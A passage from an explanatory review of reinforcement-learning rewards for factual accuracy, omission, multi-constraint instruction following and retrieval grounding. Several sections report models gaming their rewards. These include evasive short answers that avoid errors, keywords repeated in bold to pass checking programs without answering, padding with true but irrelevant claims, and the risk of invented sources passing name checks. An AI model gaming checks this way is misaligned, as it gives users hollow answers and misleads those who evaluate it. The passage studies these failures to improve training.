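| 24 of 30 | 0.774 | 3.219 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 1.096 |

When λ is 0, the short answer gets the higher reward. When λ is above about 0.048, the long answer does, although it has 6 unsupported claims and the short one has 1. But if μ is 0.1, as in the main experiment, the judge's preference changes the reward by more than the gap between the two answers in any of these columns.

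The reward needs the judge's part because the other two parts depend only on *F* and *T*, so nine supported claims score the same on those parts whether or not they answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. It scored well on both precision and detail even though it left out what he is best known for, defending John Lennon against deportation.

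### What the reward achieved

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B to reason before answering. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten responses to each of about 3,000 questions, then ran GRPO, with the corrected formula from Dr. GRPO, on another 4,000 questions. They also cut the time to check a response from about two minutes to under five seconds. The table shows averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

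| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

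The published headline results come from the "precision and judge" row, so the best-known version of this reward sets λ to 0 and has no separate term for detail. It roughly halved the number of unsupported claims and raised the number of supported claims by 23%. DPO on the same kind of data reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but it produced 25.7 supported claims and had a win rate of only 37.8%.

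Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, even though Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that it can. Part of the reason may be the "+ 1" in the formula, which gives an answer with one supported claim out of one a score of 0.5 and an answer with ten out of ten a score of 0.91. Adding a claim also raises the expected precision score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score. For the answer with 9 supported claims out of 10, this threshold is about 82%. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers it to about 73%, which helps explain why that setting produced more supported and unsupported claims.

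An answer can contain more supported claims without being better. Adding the detail reward without the judge improved both precision and detail but lowered the answers' win rate in GPT-4o's comparisons. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

Something similar may have happened on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions. The headline model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, by far the largest gain on any test. Factory-Hard was also the only test where GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. On LongFact and FAVA, the number of supported claims barely changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from making fewer unsupported claims.

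One published pair of answers shows both omission and invention falling. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a number of emergency visits. The trained model dropped both and added the hospital's address, which the original had omitted. The researchers also credit the trained model with recalling the first use of insulin coma therapy, but Manfred Sakel introduced that treatment in Europe. The study had no human evaluation and no list of required facts, so it can't show how typical this example was. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training on a smaller budget and got roughly a tenth of the published gains in precision.

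A judge does not always prevent short answers either. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to avoid errors by giving brief, evasive answers. The researchers tried rewarding answers that a judge considered more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly rose. They suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the longer originals contained so many errors. Rewarding the ratio of the number of claims in the new answer to the number in the original restored length, but this reward counts false claims as well as true ones.

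### KLCF: a checklist of what the model already knows

The second kind of reward checks for particular facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, call their method KLCF. It aims to make a model state more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't. The researchers, at Baidu, prepare the material in advance:

1. The base model, before any instruction training, answers each question eight times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
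2. A smaller model splits the answers into claims.
3. A verifier compares each claim with passages from Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
4. The supported claims become a checklist, after a filter removes duplicates and less important items. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to 11.
5. The supported and refuted claims also train a *truthfulness model*, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

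During GRPO, another model compares each new response with the checklist and marks every item as consistent (the response states it), contradictory (the response gets it wrong) or missing. Three rewards follow:

- Recall reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)
- Precision reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)
- Truthfulness reward = the truthfulness model's average score for all the claims in the response

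Suppose a checklist has 11 facts, and a response states 7 of them correctly, gets 1 wrong and leaves out 3. Its recall reward is 7/11 = 0.64 and its precision reward is 7/8 = 0.88. If its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.80, the chosen weights (a quarter recall, a quarter precision and half truthfulness) give a combined reward of 0.78. The total also includes smaller rewards and penalties for general quality, format and excessive length.

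If a response invents a scandal that the checklist doesn't mention, neither the precision reward nor the other checklist reward changes, so only the truthfulness model can catch it. That model was about 83% accurate on a test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. It never trained on claims that lacked enough information to verify or refute, although these outnumbered the refuted claims by more than four to one in the 14B data. It is therefore least prepared for plausible inventions that Wikipedia neither confirms nor refutes.

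Doing the searches in advance makes training much faster. Calculating the rewards took about 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that required searching for evidence each time. The preparation took about 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results.

### What each part of KLCF contributes

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different mixtures of the three rewards. Except in the last column, the table shows results on LongWiki, a set of questions that need long answers drawn from Wikipedia. The recall column shows claim-count recall with K set to 32. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each trained model's answers to the base model's on another test, LongFact.

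| Weights (recall / precision / truthfulness) | Claim-count recall | Precision | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Equal (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| Chosen mix (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| No recall reward (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

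The truthfulness reward alone made the model much more precise, but its claim-count recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369, or from roughly 21 supported claims per answer to 12 (counting no more than 32). The checklist alone raised recall slightly and lowered precision slightly, even though two thirds of its weight went to the precision reward, which ignores errors outside the checklist. The chosen mix improved both precision and recall over the base model.

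Claim counts also failed to capture something that affected the judge's preferences. On LongFact, training with the truthfulness reward alone raised precision from the base model's 0.685 to 0.793 and claim-count recall slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633. Yet GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers only 36.8% of the time.

How much did the checklist add beyond a simple reward for making more claims? Li and colleagues tested this with a model that had already learned to reason from another model's examples. Again on LongWiki:

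| Training | Claim-count recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.503 | 0.532 |
| GRPO, precision reward | 0.472 | 0.647 |
| GRPO, precision reward and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 |
| KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 |

Counting claims produced most of the gain in recall. KLCF did better on both measures, but not by a large margin. Its advantage may be larger than the test shows, because claim-count recall doesn't measure whether the included facts are the important ones.

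The training curves come closer to measuring omission. The recall reward for Qwen2.5-14B rose from about 0.40 to 0.75, so by the end the average response covered three quarters of its checklist. The precision reward rose from 0.88 to 0.98 over the same period. However, these figures come from the training questions and were scored by the same model that supplied the reward. The early responses were also only about 100 tokens long, so some of their omissions may have been due to brevity. A better test would build checklists for new questions and have a different model check the responses against them.

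### Facts that the base model never states

A KLCF checklist contains only facts that appeared in at least one of the base model's eight answers. If none of the eight mentions that a drug is dangerous for people with a penicillin allergy, the warning is not on the checklist, and a response that omits it can still have perfect recall.

Facts that the model knows but rarely mentions are also at risk. If the base model states a fact in one answer out of 20, the chance that all eight samples will lack it is about two in three. Training could in principle teach the model to mention such facts more often, so drawing more samples would help with them, but it would not help with facts the model never learned.

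Fox and colleagues found that models can disagree about which details matter, so the filter for importance can also remove useful facts. The checklist can't include true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

Li and colleagues say they chose this restriction deliberately because they want the model to express what it has learned, not acquire new facts. This makes sense for reducing invention, since training on unfamiliar facts can encourage it. But it also means that KLCF measures omission against what the model tends to say rather than what the reader needs. They suggest adding facts from human experts or searches, which would partly fix this problem but would also reward claims that the model may not know to be true.

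### Rewarding coverage of what the request needs

A *rubric* is a weighted list of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. Unlike a KLCF checklist, it doesn't depend on what the model being trained can already say. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding rubric coverage alone reduced omission but made the answers worse in other ways.

A reward called FORK combines coverage with a strict kind of precision. A grading model splits the response into sentences and counts those that are correct and necessary. To judge necessity, it gives each rubric item one credit and divides that credit equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter of a credit from it. Sentences with too few credits count as unnecessary. The reward is the F-score of coverage and precision.

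Qwen2.5-7B was trained on medical questions, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers. Recall here is the weighted share of rubric items that an answer covers, so it measures omission directly, unlike claim-count recall.

| Reward | Rubric recall | Correct and necessary sentences | Length relative to original | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
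| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

With coverage as the only reward, the model wrote nearly four times as much, and GPT-5.4 almost always chose the original model's answers over the new ones. FORK kept most of the improvement in recall with much shorter answers. A version of FORK that gave recall slightly more weight reached 35.8% recall and 49.0% precision. Its recall matched that of the coverage-only model, and its precision was higher than the original model's.

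How the reward combines recall and precision matters. An answer with recall of 0.1 and precision of 0.9 has a simple average of 0.5 but an F1 score of only 0.18, because in F1 a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. When Ryu and colleagues trained with the simple average, precision rose to 55.3% but recall reached only 26.2%.

This is the best evidence so far that one reward can reduce omission without adding a lot of unneeded text. It is weaker evidence about invention, because a true but unnecessary sentence lowers FORK's precision just as a false one does. On a separate scale for factual correctness, FORK's answers scored well above those from models trained with the coverage rewards but about the same as the original model's. Most of the gain in precision over the original model therefore probably came from cutting unnecessary sentences. Even the best version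 missed almost two thirds of the weighted rubric.

### One or zero: the case for a binary reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead left content out of the reward. Before training, they collected up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt. During training, a program selected the passages most relevant to each response, and a verifier checked the whole response against them. The reward was 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

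They argue that partial credit gives a model something to exploit. Under a precision score, it can dilute a false claim with irrelevant true ones or with statements too general to be wrong. Under the binary rule, adding true claims never raises the score, and an answer with an error scores 0 until the error is removed. They also argue that a precision score depends on how a program splits the response into claims, so small differences in style can change it. Checking the whole response in one pass made training two to four times faster than checking each claim.

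The rule has an obvious cost, because short answers are more likely to be free of errors. The answers with 9 supported claims out of 10 and 24 out of 30 would both score 0 if the sources contradicted even one claim in each, while a single safe sentence would score 1. (So would "I don't know", which makes the reward a way of training models to decline.)

Only the KL penalty keeps the model from leaving out content, by keeping its answers close to how it originally answered. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty too low in one experiment, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The balance between omission and invention therefore depends on the strength of a penalty that doesn't measure either.

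The verifier also flags only contradictions, and Song and colleagues found that few unsupported claims contradict the evidence, so it could easily miss an invented detail about an obscure person.

### Did the answers stay informative?

The reward worked better than these objections suggest. Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. These counts come from checking whether claims were supported, which is stricter than the check for contradictions used in training.

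On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to fixed reference answers 59.3% of the time, against 59.4% for the original model, even though the trained model's answers were shorter. This is good evidence that the model did not simply say less of everything. But Chen, Asai and colleagues did not check whether the 8.6 correct claims included the most important facts. The score on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions such as word limits, fell from 87.2 to 85.2, a small sign that the trained model left more instructions unmet.

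They compared their binary reward with a graded reward based on the share of supported claims. Across two tests of long answers, the average rate of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with the graded one. The difference in quality was larger. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the graded reward, but only to 53.9 with the binary one. However, as they describe it, the graded reward had no separate term for relevance, and in the Meta experiments, leaving out that term had made a judge like the answers less. The comparison therefore does not show that a binary reward is better than a well-designed graded one.

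*Only Say What You Know* offers a fairer comparison because its graded reward includes precision, detail and relevance. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five tests of long answers, with recall based on claim count.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |

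Results with the two rewards always differed by less than one point. The starting model made far more difference, and on Qwen3-8B, where Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains, neither reward produced much improvement. Some of the disagreement with their results may arise because F1 with claim-count recall gives less credit than precision does for removing false claims from a short answer.

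## Can training make a model satisfy every constraint in a request?

A response can fail to follow an instruction, just as it can leave out a fact. Someone who asks for a 200-word product description in French, with the price and without exclamation marks, needs the response to meet all four constraints. Training can make a model follow each instruction more often, but following all of them is much harder than following most.

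If a model satisfies each of *k* constraints with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it satisfies all of them with probability *p*ᵏ.

| Success on each constraint | All 5 met | All 10 met | All 20 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A single difficult constraint can also limit the success rate of the whole request. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always followed a ban on commas but followed instructions about the count of a specific character only 62% of the time. A request containing both will rarely have a success rate above 62%.

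### How quickly success falls

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints and checked every constraint with a program. The average success rate on each constraint closely followed this formula:

Success on each constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

When a request had eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every constraint at least half the time with up to six constraints. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

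Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of only 0.067 between two constraints. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. However, the formula *p*ᵏ doesn't work on these averages. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%, probably because the averages mix strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones.

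Vasileva's constraints are also harder than most real requests. They include writing palindromes and a sentence that correctly states its own word count. Some of the scores look odd too. GPT-5.4 Pro met 36% of constraints, while the much older Llama 3.1 70B met 45%, so something other than ability, such as a limit on output length, may have affected the results.

Asking models to plan first did not help. When models could correct their work or try five times, they handled at most one or two more constraints. Five tries helped less than half as much as they would have if failures were independent, which suggests that a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same requests.

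Constraints can also conflict. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random and found that the share followed fell from about 96% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5-mini obeyed an instruction to write valid JSON (a structured data format) and, without warning, dropped four others that this made impossible to follow, including one to write everything in lower case.

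Vasileva had removed incompatible combinations, but Anand and Chattaraj deliberately kept them. Their pool of 22 instructions included both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and about four-fifths of random sets of 20 would contain both. Much of the fall was therefore unavoidable. They report that about 12% of the compatible pairs failed together more often than expected. Their confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, however, so the true share is probably lower. Training can't make a model satisfy incompatible instructions, but it could teach the model to point out the conflict.

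### Are the missing instructions dropped or altered?

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dropped instructions from altered ones. In its test, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 exact keywords. A missing keyword counts as an omission, and a variant, such as "strategic" instead of "strategy", counts as a modification.

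| Model | Followed, 100 keywords | Followed, 500 keywords | Omissions per modification, 100 keywords | Omissions per modification, 500 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 68.9% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| o3 (high reasoning) | 98.2% | 62.8% | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4% | 48.9% | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 15.4% | 4.0 | 14.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2% | 6.7% | 24.0 | 34.9 |

As the number of keywords grew, models mostly dropped keywords rather than altering them. With 500 keywords, GPT-4.1 left out roughly 215 and altered about 40. The real difference may be somewhat smaller, because a variant counts as a modification only if it matches at least the first 80% of the keyword's letters. By that rule, "accountable" is not a modification of "accountability", although Jaroslawicz and colleagues give it as an example of one.

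Newer models do far better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that current models included all 500 keywords, so the company, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, extended the test. GPT-5.5 kept 99% accuracy up to 5,000 keywords, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half the keywords when given 2,000.

The kinds of failure also changed. At very high counts, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through the report and explained that it couldn't finish, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. With an explanation, the user at least knows that something is missing. Arize did not publish new figures that separate omissions from modifications.

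The kind of constraint matters more than the number. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of keywords in a report and still fail half of Vasileva's requests with seven constraints, because a keyword can go almost anywhere, whereas rules about sentence length, order and word count restrict the entire text.

### Rewarding constraints that a program can check

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models directly on this kind of constraint. Their method works like this:

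1. Take an ordinary request and add up to five or six constraints, excluding combinations known to conflict.
2. Have the model write 16 responses.
3. Run a short program for each constraint to check whether each response meets it.
4. Add up the points for the constraints met, with a weight for each, and use the total as the reward in GRPO.

A model therefore gets partial credit for a response that meets only some of the constraints. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) contrasts this with an all-or-nothing reward, which gives credit only to a response that meets every constraint. An all-or-nothing reward matches what the user wants, but it can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If a model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of ten constraints, only about 2% of groups of 16 responses will contain a perfect one. In the other groups, every response gets a reward of zero. With partial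 credit, a response that meets nine constraints scores higher than one that meets six.

*VerIF* (2025) found that two models were over 20% more likely to produce at least one fully correct response to a request in 64 tries than in a single try. Reinforcement learning can improve the single-try results by making those correct responses more common.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on the 25 constraint types in IFEval and 29 new ones, then tested the models on IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that were not in the training data. Tülu 3 8B, which had already had SFT and DPO, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained about 15 points on IFBench, and OLMo 2 gained about 28.

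The training therefore carried over to unseen constraints, though the models still failed more than half of IFBench. The models had already practiced some of the skills these constraints required, because the researchers had designed the training set to teach skills that models were weak in, such as counting and copying. Neither test shows how well the models would handle ten constraints at once, since IFEval has at most three per prompt and IFBench at most two.

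In a separate comparison, GRPO and DPO started from the same DPO-trained model and used identical prompts. GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). The larger IFBench gain in the main experiment probably came in large part from its training data, not only from GRPO.

### Meeting the constraints without answering the question

A program that checks for keywords doesn't measure the quality of the response. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, the prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the response had to include at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. An overtrained model, which had learned to satisfy the checks, printed the keywords in bold again and again and didn't answer the question.

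When a GPT-4.1 judge ignored the added constraints and graded how well responses answered the underlying requests, it gave the trained model lower marks overall than the original. The trained model's score on AlpacaEval also fell by more than a third.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a general reward model. A response that earned any points for satisfying its constraints gained another point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise.

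| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench (unseen constraints) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combination, which the researchers call a good solution, restored most of the lost quality but kept less than a quarter of the gain on unseen constraints. Different weights might give a better balance, and the figures for the combined reward come from only 1,100 training steps.

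*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a check that each response serves the user's actual intention, which is meant to prevent the model from exploiting the checking program. It also uses trap instructions to detect when the model does so.

### Writing a checklist for each request

Many requirements are hard to check with a program, such as a friendly tone or an explanation that covers inflation. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a language model write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 real user requests:

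1. Four small models write responses of varying quality.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the request and those responses and lists the ways a response could fail. It turns them into yes-or-no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100.
3. The model in training writes two new responses to the request.
4. The larger model scores each response on each question from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. Where a program can check the requirement exactly, its result (0 or 100) is averaged in.
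5. The weighted average of these scores decides which response is better, and DPO trains the model on the pairs that differ most on at least one question.

For example, a request for a sentence containing the word "dense" produced two questions, one about whether the word was present (weight 100) and one about whether the sentence was coherent (weight 75). A response that included the word but made no sense would score about 57 out of 100.

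The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. InFoBench breaks requests into requirements and measures the share met. The IFEval and FollowBench columns show how often a response met every constraint, and Arena-Hard tests performance on general requests.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 |
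| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 |
| One overall score from a judge | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

Training with checklists raised scores on InFoBench and FollowBench without lowering them on IFEval. On FollowBench's hardest level, the share of responses meeting all five constraints rose from 54.4% to 61.8%, although the share of individual constraints met rose only from 79.0% to 81.0%. General quality also improved slightly, so the model didn't meet more constraints at the expense of the answer.

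The gains on these tests suggest that training on everyday requests also helps models follow other instructions. They are weaker evidence than IFBench results about unseen constraints, because Viswanathan and colleagues did not keep the constraint types in training separate from those in the tests.

### What if the checklist leaves something out?

Like KLCF's lists of facts, a checklist can't be used to penalise a response for omitting something that isn't on the list. Early in the project, models sometimes learned to write a high-level overview instead of the response the user wanted. Viswanathan and colleagues then added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and suit its context. This dealt with one recurring problem, but it can't make up for specific requirements missing from a checklist.

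Checklists may be more complete when their author sees example responses to the request. In a manual review of 50 requests, the researchers rated these checklists 82% comprehensive, against 74% for checklists written from the request alone. But GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive on a larger set (64.8% against 69.2%). Training with the example-based checklists still produced a higher FollowBench score (75.3 against 72.8), though that may be because they were more specific or easier to score.

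Chen, Chen and colleagues found that models struggle to restore missing items in answer keys, which is a reason to doubt that review by another model would solve the problem. People can miss requirements too, but an expert may recognise a need the user never states.

### Rubrics written by experts

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, paid experts to write both the requests and the rubrics. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data. Each of their 1,000 training requests has 10 to 40 criteria (median 19), and some criteria are implicit. For instance, if a user fluently summarises a Spanish economics article and asks for help improving their Spanish, a list of beginner's vocabulary would follow the instruction literally but miss its purpose.

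The experts test each criterion on a judge before using it for training. They grade a reference response themselves and compare their verdict with the judge's. If the verdicts differ because the criterion is ambiguous, they rewrite it. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too.

The reward is mainly the share of required criteria that the response meets, with separate terms for bonus and penalty criteria. Experts can use the penalties to discourage unwanted additions.

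This training raised the average share of criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model met by 15.5 points on held-out requests. It also raised scores by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, another set of expert-written tests, and by 10.1 points on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, even though all the training requests had only one turn. These averages don't show how many requests the model satisfied completely.

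Even much stronger models still miss at least one constraint in most requests. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on the public version of ComplexConstraints, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of requests. GPT-5.5 did so on 38.7%. Requests average about 21 criteria, so if failures were independent, a 40% success rate would mean meeting each criterion about 96% of the time.

In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 320 AdvancedIF requests with an average of seven criteria each, using the rubric score as the reward. On 81 other requests, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The average response also became 33% shorter, so the model evidently didn't meet more criteria just by writing more. But nine extra successes is a small number, and the average training score began to fall after the third pass through the data, so more training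 was not always better.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to training too closely on a brittle rubric. Expert rubrics reduce this risk if they capture more of what the user wants.

### Do better instruction-followers invent less?

These training studies don't show how training affects factual invention. Pyatkin and colleagues measured constraints, general quality, knowledge and reasoning, but not invention in open-ended responses. Viswanathan and colleagues included no factuality benchmark. Mehta and colleagues' rubrics can contain factual criteria, but their main results combine these with other criteria and don't give a separate rate of invention. The *Autorubric* result measures rubric scores and instruction-following, not unsupported claims.

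Some constraints could encourage invention. One of Anand and Chattaraj's instructions is to name at least two sources. A program that only checks the text for names would pass a response with two invented sources and fail one that honestly says the model can't name a reliable source. Using this check as a reward would train the model to invent sources whenever it couldn't recall real ones.

IFScale has a similar problem, although it is only a test. Its prompts request a business report without supplying any company data. In one response, Grok 3 invented a company called TechNova Solutions and described its new battery factory, quantum computing research and legal filings in Delaware. The response may be acceptable as fiction, but the judge's coherence rubric explicitly excludes whether facts have supporting evidence, so IFScale can't distinguish useful detail from invention.

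Instruction following and factual accuracy can also change separately. *SciIF* (2026) found that compliance dropped steeply as scientific questions gained more constraints, even when answer accuracy stayed fairly stable. Conversely, training may teach a model to follow more instructions while its factual accuracy stays the same or gets worse.

### Counting added and faulty constraints separately

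Translating requests into machine-readable requirements makes it easier to measure both kinds of error, because each request has an exact answer key. *Intent Engine* used existing models without further training and added a fixed list of allowed constraint types, a program to validate the output, and a search for current information about the computers available. It cut unsupported constraints by 97% but faulty values by only 61%.

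The table gives the share of 716 requests with each type of error when the system used GPT-4.1 mini. Zero-shot prompts give instructions without worked examples, while few-shot prompts include a few.

| Method | Unsupported constraints | Wrong or missing values | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 30.5% | 19.6% | 10.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 15.4% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
| Intent Engine | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.4% |

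Adding examples to the prompt halved the rate of unsupported constraints but increased the rate of faulty values. Intent Engine reduced both.

Values are harder to get right partly because some requests depend on changing information. To place a service on the computer with the lowest memory use, for example, the system has to look up which computer that is. It got none of these constraints right in the more complex requests without its search component, compared with an F1 score between 0.62 and 0.71 when it could search.

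Some of the 97% fall in unsupported constraints came from Intent Engine declining to translate invalid requests, so the figure doesn't only measure how well it translates valid ones. The dataset contains 195 requests that are ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise invalid, and the system correctly rejected 98.5% of them.

On the 521 valid requests, the system's total F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the best prompting method. The system can't have dropped most of what users asked for and still scored that high, but the published results don't include recall separately, so the rate of dropped constraints is unknown. Developers could use the same answer keys to train a model with separate penalties for added, missing and faulty constraints, then measure whether all three errors became less common.

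## Does grounding answers in retrieved documents reduce omission as well as invention?

Intent Engine's search component is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which developers also use to answer ordinary questions. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, credit it with filling gaps in a model's knowledge, updating that knowledge without retraining, and making answers easier to trace. A typical system works like this:

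1. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them.
2. A search engine compares the user's question with the passages, by shared words or by similarity of meaning, and picks the closest few.
3. The system adds those passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer, often with a citation after each statement.

Grounding answers in retrieved documents usually reduces invention. Its effect on omission depends on what the search finds and what the training rewards. Several training methods have made models cite more accurately but omit more of what the documents contain.

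### Two ways to lose a fact

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, trace omissions in retrieval-based systems either to the search missing a passage or to the model leaving out information from a passage the search found.

The losses multiply. Suppose a complete answer needs 50 facts. If the search finds 80% of them, the model sees 40, and if it uses 90% of those, the answer contains 36:

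Recall = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Every sentence in that answer could be supported by a retrieved passage, so its precision could be 100% even with 14 facts missing. Four of the 14 are in the retrieved passages, so someone could find them by comparing the passages with the answer. The other 10 are not in the prompt, so a model that used every retrieved fact would still reach a recall of only 80%. A model can sometimes supply a missing fact from memory, but training for grounding discourages this.

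### Do models decline when the documents are not enough?

A well-grounded model should say so when the search fails. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is wrong. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whole test sets by this definition, after it matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

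Adding documents made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of declining fell from 84% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. However, the documents are meant to let the model answer, and these averages mix questions that the documents could answer with ones they could not. Gemini's 100% also comes from a set that includes questions whose answers change over time, which a model can sensibly decline without documents.

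The 115 questions with human labels give a clearer picture. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that were correct, declined and wrong.

| Model | Sufficient documents | Insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

When the documents were insufficient, all four models declined to answer at least half the time, but three still gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. On the larger test sets, wrong answers tended to outnumber refusals. These models date from mid-2024, and newer ones may do better.

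A rule that makes the model decline every question the documents don't fully answer would cause omissions. On the larger sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes because the documents filled one gap in what they knew.

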